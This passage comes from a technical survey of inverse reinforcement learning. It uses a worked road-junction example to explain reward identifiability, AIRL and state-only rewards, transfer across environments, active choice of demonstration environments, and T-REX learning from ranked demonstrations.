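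More trips would only bring the estimate closer to the same wrong value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that, for rewards built from features that identify the weights, the squared distance between the estimated and best-fitting weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, even if no such reward explains the demonstrator. The best-fitting weights need not be the true ones. After 10,000 trips, the estimate for our first driver would typically be within about 0.02 of −1.92.

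There is also a trade-off between imitation and extrapolation. If the learner has a separate reward for each place, it can match the driver's choices as closely as we like, but its reward at z is not meaningful. With a single weight, the reward at z follows from the rewards at x and y, but the learner now takes N about once in 38 trips, which the driver never does. Ho and Ermon describe the same limitation, that methods with a restricted class of rewards can fail to imitate because they have to encode the demonstrator's behaviour as a member of that class.

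### Training the reward through the learner

Neural networks can represent almost any reward, so the training method matters more when they are used. In 2023, Szot and colleagues compared the rewards learned by several maximum-entropy methods and by their own method, BC-IRL. Their simplest task was to move a point across a plane to a goal in the centre, given four demonstrations that formed an X. The maximum-entropy methods learned a reward that was high along the X and uniformly low everywhere else. BC-IRL learned a smooth reward that increased steadily towards the goal from every side.

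BC-IRL alternates between two steps. It first improves the learner's policy slightly using the current reward. It then measures the squared difference between the learner's actions and the demonstrated ones, and differentiates through the policy update to find what change in the reward would have made that difference smaller. The learner explores during training, so the reward has to guide it usefully from states that aren't in the demonstrations.

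To test the rewards, the researchers froze them and trained new policies from starting points well away from the original ones. With BC-IRL's reward, the point finished at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.36 for an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL and 0.53 for adversarial IRL. These averages come from only three training runs, and the standard errors for the last two methods were larger than their averages.

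The evidence from a simulated robot arm is stronger. In the 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for targets in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the tests used larger cubes. The table gives the success rates.

| Side of the test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, adversarial IRL reward | Behaviour cloning, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% |
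| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% |

Within the original cube, the two rewards gave similar success rates, 100% and 96%, so ordinary imitation tests would not have revealed the difference. Extra demonstrations didn't help adversarial IRL. In a separate comparison on the largest cube, it succeeded 42% of the time with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100.

BC-IRL had no extra information about states outside the demonstrations. Its objective is still a form of visitation matching, since the learner scores best by reproducing the demonstrated actions. Its training process found a different reward among the many that fit, and a reward that guides a learner back towards demonstrated behaviour happens to suit a reaching task. The demonstrators also succeeded at these tasks. But if a driver mostly takes L, a reward trained to make the learner imitate that driver would still favour x.

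Part of BC-IRL's advantage was also that learners trained faster with its reward. The X-shaped reward peaked near the goal, and a learner using adversarial IRL's reward got within 0.08 of the goal when trained three times as long. When the researchers added an obstacle to the plane, BC-IRL's lead over exact maximum-entropy IRL nearly disappeared (0.79 against 0.83), and a hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal beat BC-IRL's.

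Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) note in *GIFT* that when a robot learns a reward from demonstrations of packing a paintbrush, that reward may give arbitrary values to situations that involve modelling clay, even if the person wanted to pack art supplies in general. They keep the learned reward but change what it is applied to. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the demonstrations with behaviour the person did not prefer and describes the person's likely intention. When a new object such as clay appears, the model assesses whether it serves that intention. If the clay does, the robot evaluates it as though it were the paintbrush. Otherwise, the robot treats it as irrelevant.

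Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects, using a linear reward from maximum-entropy IRL. They measured how often the reward picked whichever of two trajectories the person would prefer. Their method beat the next-best alternative by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. Matching objects by appearance confused a paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and matching them by name confused it with a toothbrush. The language model also did worse without a description of the intention, so the demonstrations helped by indicating which kind of similarity mattered, while the knowledge that clay is an art supply came from the language model. The method depends on the language model describing the intention at the right level of generality. In these experiments, it also received clean labels for the objects instead of having to recognise them.

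### Deciding without more information

Without such outside knowledge, an analyst still has to deal with the many rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing approaches by how they handle risk. Most methods pick one fitting reward arbitrarily and work well only if it is close to the true one. Others protect against the worst case among the fitting rewards, or minimise the average loss over all of them.

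Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applied the cautious approach to a larger set of rewards. Their method, PAGAR, considers every reward under which the best policy beats the demonstrator by no more than a chosen margin. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the feasible set excludes the true reward, but a set with a margin above zero can include it. PAGAR trains one policy to do well across the whole set. It trains a second policy to do as well as possible under the current reward, while searching the set for the reward under which the first policy falls furthest behind the second. It then trains the first policy to reduce that gap and repeats the process.

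We can solve this problem exactly for our driver if we assign rewards to places and limit each reward to between 0 and 3. The set includes the true reward only if the margin is at least 1.62, the driver's suboptimality. With that margin, the policy with the smallest worst-case loss takes L with probability 4/9, R with probability 1/3 and N with probability 2/9. It earns 1.60 under the true reward, more than the driver's 1.08 but less than the 1.80 from choosing roads at random. With a margin of zero, the policy never takes N. Widening the set makes the learner rely less on the driver's habits, but it adds no information about which road is better.

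Zhou and Li prove that PAGAR's policy will be acceptable if its set of candidate rewards meets certain conditions. The set must contain rewards that score every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one and rank policies correctly across a wide range near the top. Some policy close to the demonstrator must also score close to the best possible under every reward in the set. They expect these conditions to hold mainly for tasks where each attempt either succeeds or fails and the demonstrator succeeds. In their 2024 experiments on small mazes, adding PAGAR to GAIL and a related method produced good policies from ten demonstrations with less training. The combined methods also outperformed the original ones in mazes with other layouts. These tests measured the policies, and PAGAR doesn't aim to return a single correct reward.

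Lazzati and Metelli argued in 2025 that guarding against the worst case can be too conservative and hard to compute, so they minimized the average loss across the candidate rewards instead. A policy's average loss is the average of the best possible returns, which doesn't depend on the policy, minus the average of the policy's own returns. Because return is linear in the reward, the policy's average return equals its return under the average reward, called the centroid. The analyst can therefore compute the centroid and plan with it as if it were the true reward.

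The feasible set is unbounded, so the average exists only over a bounded part of it, and the choice of that part affects the result. Lazzati and Metelli showed that letting every reward vary between −1 and 1 with equal weight makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit the values of states and the losses from wrong actions so that every deterministic policy in the original environment has the same weight.

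For a perfect demonstrator, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the demonstrator's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In unvisited states, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, one divided by the number of actions, which lies between those two values. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the centroid is again log π(a | u), provided that the demonstrator visits every state and sometimes takes each action there. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero in real data, the algorithm raises any probability below a chosen threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, an action that never appears gets a reward of −4.6, the lowest possible, and so does every action in a state that never appears.

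In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction in which each movement action takes the agent, then planned with these centroids. The resulting policies mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions wherever they could. They closely resembled a policy chosen to match the demonstrator's original visitation counts as far as the reversed movements allowed, except that they weighted all visited states equally. Averaging over all the rewards that the demonstrations don't rule out therefore produces something close to imitation.

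The method also assumes that the analyst has the right model of the demonstrator's behaviour. If we treat our driver as soft-optimal and use the same threshold, the centroid gives −0.22 for L, −1.61 for R and −4.6 for N, which is the reverse of the true order.

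## Reusing a learned reward when the environment changes

Suppose N is closed and a perfect driver at the junction always takes R, worth 1.8, over L, worth 0.9. The advantage of an action is the return from taking it minus the best return available in that state. For this driver it is 0 for R, −0.9 for L, and 0 at x and y, where there is no choice. Used as a reward, the advantage function fits the driver's behaviour and keeps the true difference in return between any two policies. If the roads are then swapped, so that L leads to y and R leads to x, an agent that optimises the advantage function still takes R and earns a true return of 0.9, while an agent with the true reward takes L and earns 1.8.

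### Why shaping stops cancelling

The advantage function is a shaped version of the true reward, with potentials of −1.8 at the junction, −1 at x and −2 at y. Potential shaping is harmless in the original environment because its terms cancel along a path. But the amount subtracted for the next state is part of the reward for the action, and it was calculated for the old destination. If the dynamics change from P to P′, the shaped reward for taking a in u can be rewritten as

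r(u, a) + Φ(u) − γ Σ P′(u′ | u, a) Φ(u′) + γ Σ [P′(u′ | u, a) − P(u′ | u, a)] Φ(u′).

The terms before the last sum are the true reward, shaped correctly for the new environment. The last sum is an error that the agent treats as extra reward. After the swap, this error is 0.9 × (−2 + 1) = −0.9 for L and +0.9 for R, which is just enough to exchange the values of the two roads. The driver's behaviour doesn't limit the size of the potentials, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

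The reward fails after the swap because the potential is attached to the action. If the reward were −0.9 for arriving at x and 0 for arriving at y, whichever road the agent used, it would be shaped by the same potentials, and the agent would still go to y after the swap.

A soft-optimal demonstrator's mistakes help, but they leave the same potentials undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a learned reward transfers exactly to every environment in a neighbourhood of the original only if the data determine the true reward up to a constant. Data from one demonstrator in one environment can't determine an unrestricted reward that closely, so the analyst has to restrict the rewards or watch demonstrators in more than one environment.

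### Adversarial IRL and state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues took the first course in 2017 with adversarial IRL, or AIRL. It uses the discriminator that receives the learner's own action probabilities as an input, but splits the function f inside it into two parts:

f(u, a, u′) = g(u) + γ h(u′) − h(u).

After training, the analyst keeps the function g as the reward and discards h, which is included to absorb the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it can't encode "take R". The learner is trained on log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. This equals f − log π, so it already includes an entropy bonus.

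At convergence, f is the soft advantage under the true reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, that means

g(u) + γ h(u′) − h(u) = r(u) + γ V(u′) − V(u)

for every u and every u′ that the agent can reach from it in one step. Write k(u) for V(u) − h(u). The equation becomes g(u) − r(u) + k(u) = γ k(u′). The left side doesn't mention the next state, so k must be equal at all the states that are one step from u. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. When all states are linked, a condition they call decomposability, k is the same everywhere and g differs from the true reward by a constant.

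The junction links x and y, since s leads to both. Take a soft-optimal driver at temperature 1, with N still closed, who chooses R with probability 0.711 and L with probability 0.289. Each place has only one way out, so f is 0 there and g(x) = h(x), g(y) = h(y), if we set h to zero at the end of the trip. The log of the ratio of the driver's probabilities is 0.9, and it must equal 0.9 × [h(y) − h(x)]. So g is higher at y by exactly 1, the true difference, and after the swap an agent that optimises g takes L. (No state leads back to s, so the junction isn't fully decomposable, but the reward at s doesn't affect the choice of road.)

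Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is decomposable, any state-only reward that produces the same soft-optimal policy equals the true one up to a constant, and therefore transfers to all dynamics. They also proved that a reward that transfers to all dynamics must be state-only. The second proof uses a three-state loop in which two actions are exchanged, much like the swapped roads.

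Both statements are too broad. The reward for arriving at x or y depends on the next state and still transfers to all dynamics, so the second theorem excludes only dependence on the action. The first statement fails when the dynamics are random. Suppose both roads lead to x or y with equal probability. Then x and y are linked, but the driver's choice of road gives no information about their rewards, so any pair of rewards fits.

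In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues give a condition, which they trace to Cao and colleagues, that also covers random dynamics. Let T_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action a. Demonstrations from one environment determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the differences T_a − T_b, stacked for all pairs of actions, have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. This means that for every non-constant potential, there must be a state where two actions lead to different expected next values of that potential. With deterministic dynamics, the condition is equivalent to decomposability. On the coin-toss roads, all the differences are zero, so the condition fails.

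The demonstrator's behaviour can't confirm that the true reward depends only on the state, so that assumption needs outside support. If x and y are both worth 2 but L has a toll of 0.9, L and R are again worth 0.9 and 1.8. The driver therefore behaves exactly as before, and AIRL again concludes that y is worth 1 more than x. After the swap, its agent takes L to reach y, pays the toll and earns 0.9, while R would have earned 1.8. The advantage function gets the right answer here, though it failed when the places differed in value.

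AIRL also assumes soft-optimal behaviour. With N closed, the state-only reward learned from our original driver, who takes L four times in five, is 1.54 higher at x than at y. This reward transfers perfectly after the swap, but so does its error. An agent that maximises it takes R to reach x and earns 0.9, whereas copying the driver's habit of taking L would earn 1.62.

### How state-only rewards did in tests

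In 2017, Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states, 4 actions, random transition probabilities and a reward in only one state. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and an agent optimising it under new random dynamics did as well as one with the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL returned a shaped advantage function, and an agent optimising that function under the new dynamics did only slightly better than one acting at random.

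They then moved the wall in a small maze, so that an agent that had learned to pass it on the left now had to pass it on the right. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards still rewarded the agent for following the old path, which the wall now blocked. In the hardest test, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn and crawl on its other two legs.

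Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered performance in the original environments. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, state-only AIRL scored 892, while AIRL with an action-dependent reward scored 1,840 and the demonstrator 1,811. Fu and colleagues also observed that a reward can stop giving the signal it gave to earlier versions of the learner, which makes it hard to optimise from scratch, so they kept samples from the last 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data.

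Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reached a state-only reward by a different route. Their method matches only how often the learner visits each state, ignoring actions, and has no discriminator reward that changes with the learner. It trains a soft-optimal policy for the current reward r_θ, measures the mismatch between the learner's and the demonstrator's state frequencies, and changes the reward's parameters θ to reduce it. For a family of mismatch measures called f-divergences, the slope is

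(1 / λT) · Cov( Σₜ k(ρ_E(uₜ) / ρ_θ(uₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(uₜ) ),

where T is the length of a path, ρ_E and ρ_θ are the two sets of state frequencies, k is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen measure, and the covariance is over the learner's paths. Following the slope downhill raises the reward of paths through states that the learner visits too seldom.

The resulting reward can train a new agent. In the 2020 tests, with one demonstration, agents trained from scratch on f-IRL's rewards reached between 82% and 102% of the demonstrator's return on four simulated robots. For recovering the true reward, however, Ni and colleagues rely on Fu and colleagues' first theorem, so the same conditions apply. They also repeated the disabled-ant test:

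| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied by GAIL (Fu and colleagues) | −58.8 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| State-only f-IRL reward | 141.1 |
| State-only maximum-entropy IRL reward | 145.5 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The scores for AIRL and the true reward are identical in the two papers, so the second paper probably didn't test AIRL independently. Plain maximum-entropy IRL did as well as f-IRL when its reward depended only on the state, which suggests that this restriction matters more than the training method. The best learned reward still led to less than half the score of the true reward.

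Another of Ni and colleagues' experiments shows that a state-only reward may carry little information about what anyone wants. They replaced the demonstrations with a target of visiting every part of a square room equally often, starting from the bottom left corner. The learned reward rose with distance from that corner, even though no part of the room was more desirable than another, because a learner needs more incentive to reach distant places. An agent that optimised the same reward from the opposite corner would have little reason to leave it.

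In later comparisons, Ni and colleagues could not get AIRL above 19% of the demonstrator's return on any of the four robots, despite what they call "tremendous tuning". They had replaced its original learning algorithm with soft actor-critic, which maximises return plus entropy and reuses old experience. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this replacement can improve AIRL's imitation if the policy gets several updates per discriminator update, but that it makes the learned reward worse. In their derivation, the reward contains the extra term γλ · E[log π(a′ | u′)], which depends on the policy and hence on the original dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that has no entropy term and using soft actor-critic only in the new environment. They report better transfer with this approach in mazes and with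 the ant.

The extra term appears because their derivation includes the entropy bonus in the learner's objective but not in the demonstrator's. In Fu and colleagues' proof, both objectives include the bonus and the term vanishes. So the argument is about a wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour, and it doesn't show that entropy bonuses are incompatible with transfer.

The same group's other explanation, in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), is less convincing. They replace decomposability with the requirement that P − I have rank n − 1, where P contains the next-state probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, averaged over its actions, and I is the identity matrix. They prove that large random matrices almost always meet this requirement, because one singular value of P − I is zero and the rest approach 1 as the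 number of states grows. They conclude that poor transfer must come from the learning algorithm rather than AIRL's design.

But averaging over the actions removes the differences between them that reveal the reward. If every action has the same effect, P − I can have rank n − 1 even though the demonstrator's choices carry no information. The rank requirement is therefore not sufficient, and it isn't necessary either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example with three states in a chain. The middle state leads to itself or to either end with probability 1/3 each, and the agent can't leave an end once it gets there. P − I has rank 1 instead of the required 2. Yet if the three moves are separate actions, the agent's choices between them determine a state-only reward up to a constant. The random-matrix result therefore leaves open how often AIRL's conditions hold in practice.

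### Watching demonstrators in two environments

With demonstrators in two environments, the analyst no longer has to assume that the reward doesn't depend on actions. Suppose we watch soft-optimal drivers with the same true reward at the original junction and at the one with swapped roads. Let d be the reward for choosing R minus the reward for choosing L, and let p be the reward at y minus the reward at x. From the drivers' choice probabilities, we find that the total advantage of R is d + 0.9p = 0.9 at the original junction and d − 0.9p = −0.9 at the swapped one. The only solution is d = 0 and p = 1. If R's advantage at the original junction had come from a toll on L instead, both drivers would have favoured R by 0.9, and we would have found d = 0.9 and p = 0. We still can't determine whether a constant has been added to the rewards for both roads or both places, but such a constant can't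 change any choice between the roads.

Rolland and colleagues worked this out for environments in general. The reward formula for a soft-optimal demonstrator must hold in both, so

λ log π₁(a | u) + v₁(u) − γ₁ Σ P₁(u′ | u, a) v₁(u′) = λ log π₂(a | u) + v₂(u) − γ₂ Σ P₂(u′ | u, a) v₂(u′).

With n states and m actions, this is a system of nm linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one unknown always stays free. The demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the system, which consists of the blocks

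[ I − γ₁T¹_a , I − γ₂T²_a ]

stacked for all actions a, has rank 2n − 1. Here T¹_a and T²_a are the matrices of next-state probabilities in the two environments. Put differently, a reward that counts as shaping in both environments has to be a constant.

The dynamics can be the same if the discounts differ. At the original junction, a driver with a discount of 0.5 would give the equation d + 0.5p = 0.5. Subtracting this from the first driver's equation leaves 0.4p = 0.4, so p = 1. The rank condition for this case is the same as the one for a state-only reward and a single demonstrator.

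In their 2022 simulations with 18 states and 5 actions, all 100 pairs of randomly generated dynamics met the condition. Two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped into a neighbouring cell also met it.

Some features of an environment make it impossible to recover the full reward, however many demonstrators we watch. Suppose a driver's state includes the weather, which changes independently of the driving. A bonus on rainy days adds the same amount to every policy's return, so we can't infer it from how anyone drives. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with any variable whose changes depend only on its own past, and they note that such variables are common in economics. But a reward with an unknown rain bonus still produces the right driving, so they also give a condition for transfer to a third environment. Every reward that fits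 the first two demonstrators leads to an optimal policy there if and only if watching a third demonstrator in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

They applied this to a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model has 400 states, so the rank would have to be 799 to determine the reward, but it was only 552. The rewards that fitted firms facing volatility of 0.02 and 0.04 nevertheless predicted behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. When they also supplied the three features that make up the true reward (sales, remaining capital and investment), the data determined the reward exactly.

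### Two environments that are nearly the same

Rank is a yes-or-no property. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that relying on it can badly mislead an analyst who has a finite number of demonstrations. The paper's example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount is 0.9, and the demonstrators are soft-optimal at temperature 1.

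- In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- In the second, it is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this by a small amount β.

The first demonstrator's actions have no effect, so it chooses evenly among them. Every reward that depends only on the state fits this behavior, including the true reward multiplied by −1. The second demonstrator's actions have almost no effect. Its suboptimality under the negated reward is at most proportional to β, which would be too small to distinguish from zero in a realistic sample. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

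In a third environment, an agent in state 1 stays there for good, and an agent in state 0 can stay or move to state 1. Starting in either state with equal probability, an agent that optimises the negated reward loses about 4.81 compared with the best achievable return plus entropy bonus. In state 0 it chooses to leave only about 4% of the time, although state 1 would pay 1 at every step. (The paper's printed definition puts the choice in state 1 instead, but that version would give a loss of about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 matches the one described here.)

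The junction example illustrates the same point less dramatically. If the swapped roads are replaced by roads that lead to the wrong place once in a hundred trips, the second driver's equation becomes d + 0.882p = 0.882. The two equations are still different, so in principle they still determine d and p. But subtracting them leaves 0.018p = 0.018, so an error of 0.01 in either driver's estimated preference changes p by 0.56, compared with less than 0.006 when the roads are fully swapped. Estimating a driver's preference to within about 0.01 takes nearly 50,000 trips.

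Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how much environments differ. For each environment, the shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero, because a constant reward is a shaping term in every environment. If the second is also zero, the subspaces share a non-constant reward and the rank condition fails.

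After we set aside the harmless common shifts, the angle at the junction is 84 degrees for the swapped roads and 0.6 degrees for the roads that rarely mislead.

Their main guarantee concerns a learned reward under which both demonstrators' suboptimality is at most ε. In any environment whatever, an agent that optimises it loses at most

ε / [η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2)],

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem. The geometry behind the formula is simple. Each demonstrator confines the learned reward to a thin layer around its own plane of fitting rewards. Where two planes cross at a wide angle, the layers overlap only near the true reward. Where they are almost parallel, the overlap is long, and the learned reward can be far from the true one. Reducing the angle from 90 degrees to 10 weakens the bound about 66 times,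 and reducing it to 1 degree weakens it about 6,600 times.

Another theorem shows that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to environments that have changed only slightly, meaning that their largest principal angle from the original is small.

The constants make both guarantees hard to use. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound includes the factor exp(2R / [(1 − γ)τ]), where R is the largest possible reward and τ the temperature. For R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is about 485 million, and it grows as the temperature falls. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that these are worst-case bounds and that using a different measure of randomness, the Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential. Their 2024 simulations support the bounds' ranking, though not necessarily their numerical values. They learned rewards from two demonstrators on a grid, one in a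 north wind and one in an east wind, and varied the wind strength. Stronger winds gave larger angles, more accurate rewards and better transfer, both to a south wind and to a grid where each action had the effect another action had before.

### Choosing where to watch

If the choice of environments matters this much, the analyst may want to choose them deliberately. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for choosing where to request the next demonstration.

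The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator is soft-optimal at a known temperature, and that the environments come from a finite list. For each environment, it calculates how sharply the soft-optimal policy would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. If the policy would not respond, as with shaping or unreachable states, demonstrations from that environment give no information about that combination. The algorithm adds up the information from the demonstrations so far and picks the environment that would add the most about the least certain combinations. Because the calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, the algorithm starts with a warm-up that cycles through the environments.

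Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the largest loss in any listed environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. An environment off the list may have an additional loss that no amount of data can remove, caused by parts of the reward that matter there but can't be learned from any listed environment. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the guarantees include an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality, so imperfect demonstrators remain a problem for this method.

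The rewards learned from 100 demonstrations in a set of ten environments were tested on 1,000 unseen environments. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred poorly between any two environments. In the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
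|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly different sets, most of the benefit came from seeing several environments, and choosing among them added little. The last two rows show that when all the demonstrations came from one environment, a copied policy did better in new environments than a policy optimised for a learned reward. This is some evidence against the view that a reward transfers better than a policy.

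The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 mazes, where actively choosing mazes took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that going through them in turn reached with 100. This result came from the version without the warm-up, which the theorems don't cover. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. In an open maze without a reachable goal, a soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly, which shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same. The experiments used small simulated problems with at most 49 states, and the researchers leave neural-network rewards for future work.

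### Carrying less error into the new environment

Even when the analyst knows which reward to use among those that fit the demonstrations, estimating it from limited data introduces errors, and planning in the new environment can amplify them. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling these errors. The modular method learns the reward from the original environment, freezes it, and then plans with it in the new one. The paper's coupled method solves for both environments together.

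The original and new environments each have an equation that the correct solution satisfies exactly. The first links the demonstrator's action probabilities to a value function, from which the reward follows. The second links the reward to the value of each action in the new environment. A fitted solution satisfies the first equation only approximately, and the modular method treats the remainder as part of the reward. The coupled method adds a correction to the second equation equal to the effect the remainder would have had. Small errors of this kind then cancel to first order, so only their squares and products matter. The correction does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment.

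Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using 2,500 simulated patients from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one. The coupled method reduced the average squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment policies hardly changed, and their loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, but a more accurate estimate of how well patients will do could be useful in itself.

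With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer, and whether it is right depends on an assumption made before estimation. To select one reward among those that fit, the analyst fixes the average reward in every state under some chosen policy. In the sepsis test, this meant fixing the reward for giving no treatment. At the junction with N closed, an analyst who makes such an assumption can attribute the whole difference between the roads to a reward of 0.9 for taking R. If the difference lies in the places instead, both methods will produce policies that take R more often than L after the swap, however many trips we record.

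## What rankings of demonstrations add

The methods so far have used records of what demonstrators did and assumptions about why they did it. A ranking adds someone's judgement of which demonstrations were better. Suppose our original driver, who mostly takes L, says that the trip to y was better than the trip to x. Habit may lead the driver to x on most days, but we now know that going to y instead is an improvement. Under soft optimality, we inferred the opposite from the visitation counts.

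The earlier reward has a single weight w on a feature worth 1 at x, 2 at y and 3 at z. Matching the driver's counts gave a weight of −1.92, which put z last. The driver's judgement requires 2w to be greater than w, so w must be positive, which makes z the best of the three places. An agent that optimises this reward always takes N and earns 2.7, more than the driver earned on any trip.

The judgement would be just as informative if the driver took L ninety-nine times in a hundred, because it doesn't depend on how often each trip occurred. But if the driver always took L, there would be no other trip to compare it with. The judgement also rules out the zero reward and every other constant reward, since under these, no trip is better than another.

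If each place has its own reward, we learn from the comparison only that r(y) is greater than r(x), and r(z) could be anything. An agent that chooses R on this basis beats the driver's average but only equals the driver's best trips. The ranking gives the direction of improvement, but we need the shared feature to extend it to z, which the driver has never visited.

### Training a reward on ranked demonstrations

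In 2019, Brown and colleagues built a method for neural networks on this idea, called trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX). It needs demonstrations ordered from worst to best, and only the states in them, not the actions. Write R̂(τ) for the sum of the learned rewards over the states of a trajectory τ. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the model gives that judgement the probability

P(τⱼ beats τᵢ) = exp R̂(τⱼ) / [exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)],

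and training minimises the sum of −log P over the ranked pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which developers of language models also use to fit rewards to human preferences.

For the junction with a single weight, the probability that y beats x is 1/(1 + exp(−w)). The weight from visitation matching gives the driver's judgement that y is better a probability of 13%. Raising w always raises this probability, so one comparison determines the sign of the weight but not its size. If we asked the driver many times and they favoured y three times in four, the best-fitting weight would be log 3, or about 1.10.

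T-REX fits its reward by solving an ordinary classification problem, and trains a policy only after the reward is finished. GAIL and adversarial IRL have to train a policy alongside the reward.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for training a network that takes game screens as input. T-REX therefore cuts the trajectories into fragments and labels each pair of fragments according to the ranking of the trajectories they came from. This produces thousands of labels, though some are wrong because a good game can contain a stretch of poor play. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues added the rule that the fragment from the better game must not start earlier than the one from the worse game. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one. It also favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, which is an assumption about games that the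 ranking doesn't contain.

The demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents that were still learning the task. Brown and colleagues recorded 12 playthroughs of each Atari game at successive stages of an agent's training, and hid the score and remaining lives from the reward network. For three simulated robots that had to run forwards, they used 9 to 40 trajectories and averaged the rewards of five networks. In the main experiments, they ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, so the rankings contained no mistakes. They also collected rankings from paid online workers, who watched pairs of playthroughs and chose the better one. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the best demonstration and GAIL.

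| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking (share of pairs correct) | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 (63%) | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253 (88%) | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 (59%) | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 (78%) | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 (80%) | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 (76%) | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 (80%) | 0 |
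| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 (85%) | 370 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. With the workers' rankings, it beat the best demonstration in five. These results use the best of three training runs, which an analyst could not identify without the true score.

T-REX's demonstrations were also poor, which left a lot of room for improvement. An earlier method that combined demonstrations with 3,400 preference labels beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations scored on average 38 times higher than T-REX's.

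### What the scores reveal about the rewards

GAIL's scores reflect imperfect training, so they don't measure the limit on visitation matching. A learner that matched its demonstrations would score about as well as they did. Brown and colleagues gave GAIL demonstrations from the best stage of each agent's training, so its score of 0.3 in Breakout is a failure to train. With the one-legged hopper robot, GAIL covered a distance of 8.1, while the best demonstration covered 3.7. An imperfectly trained matching method can therefore score above or below its demonstrations.

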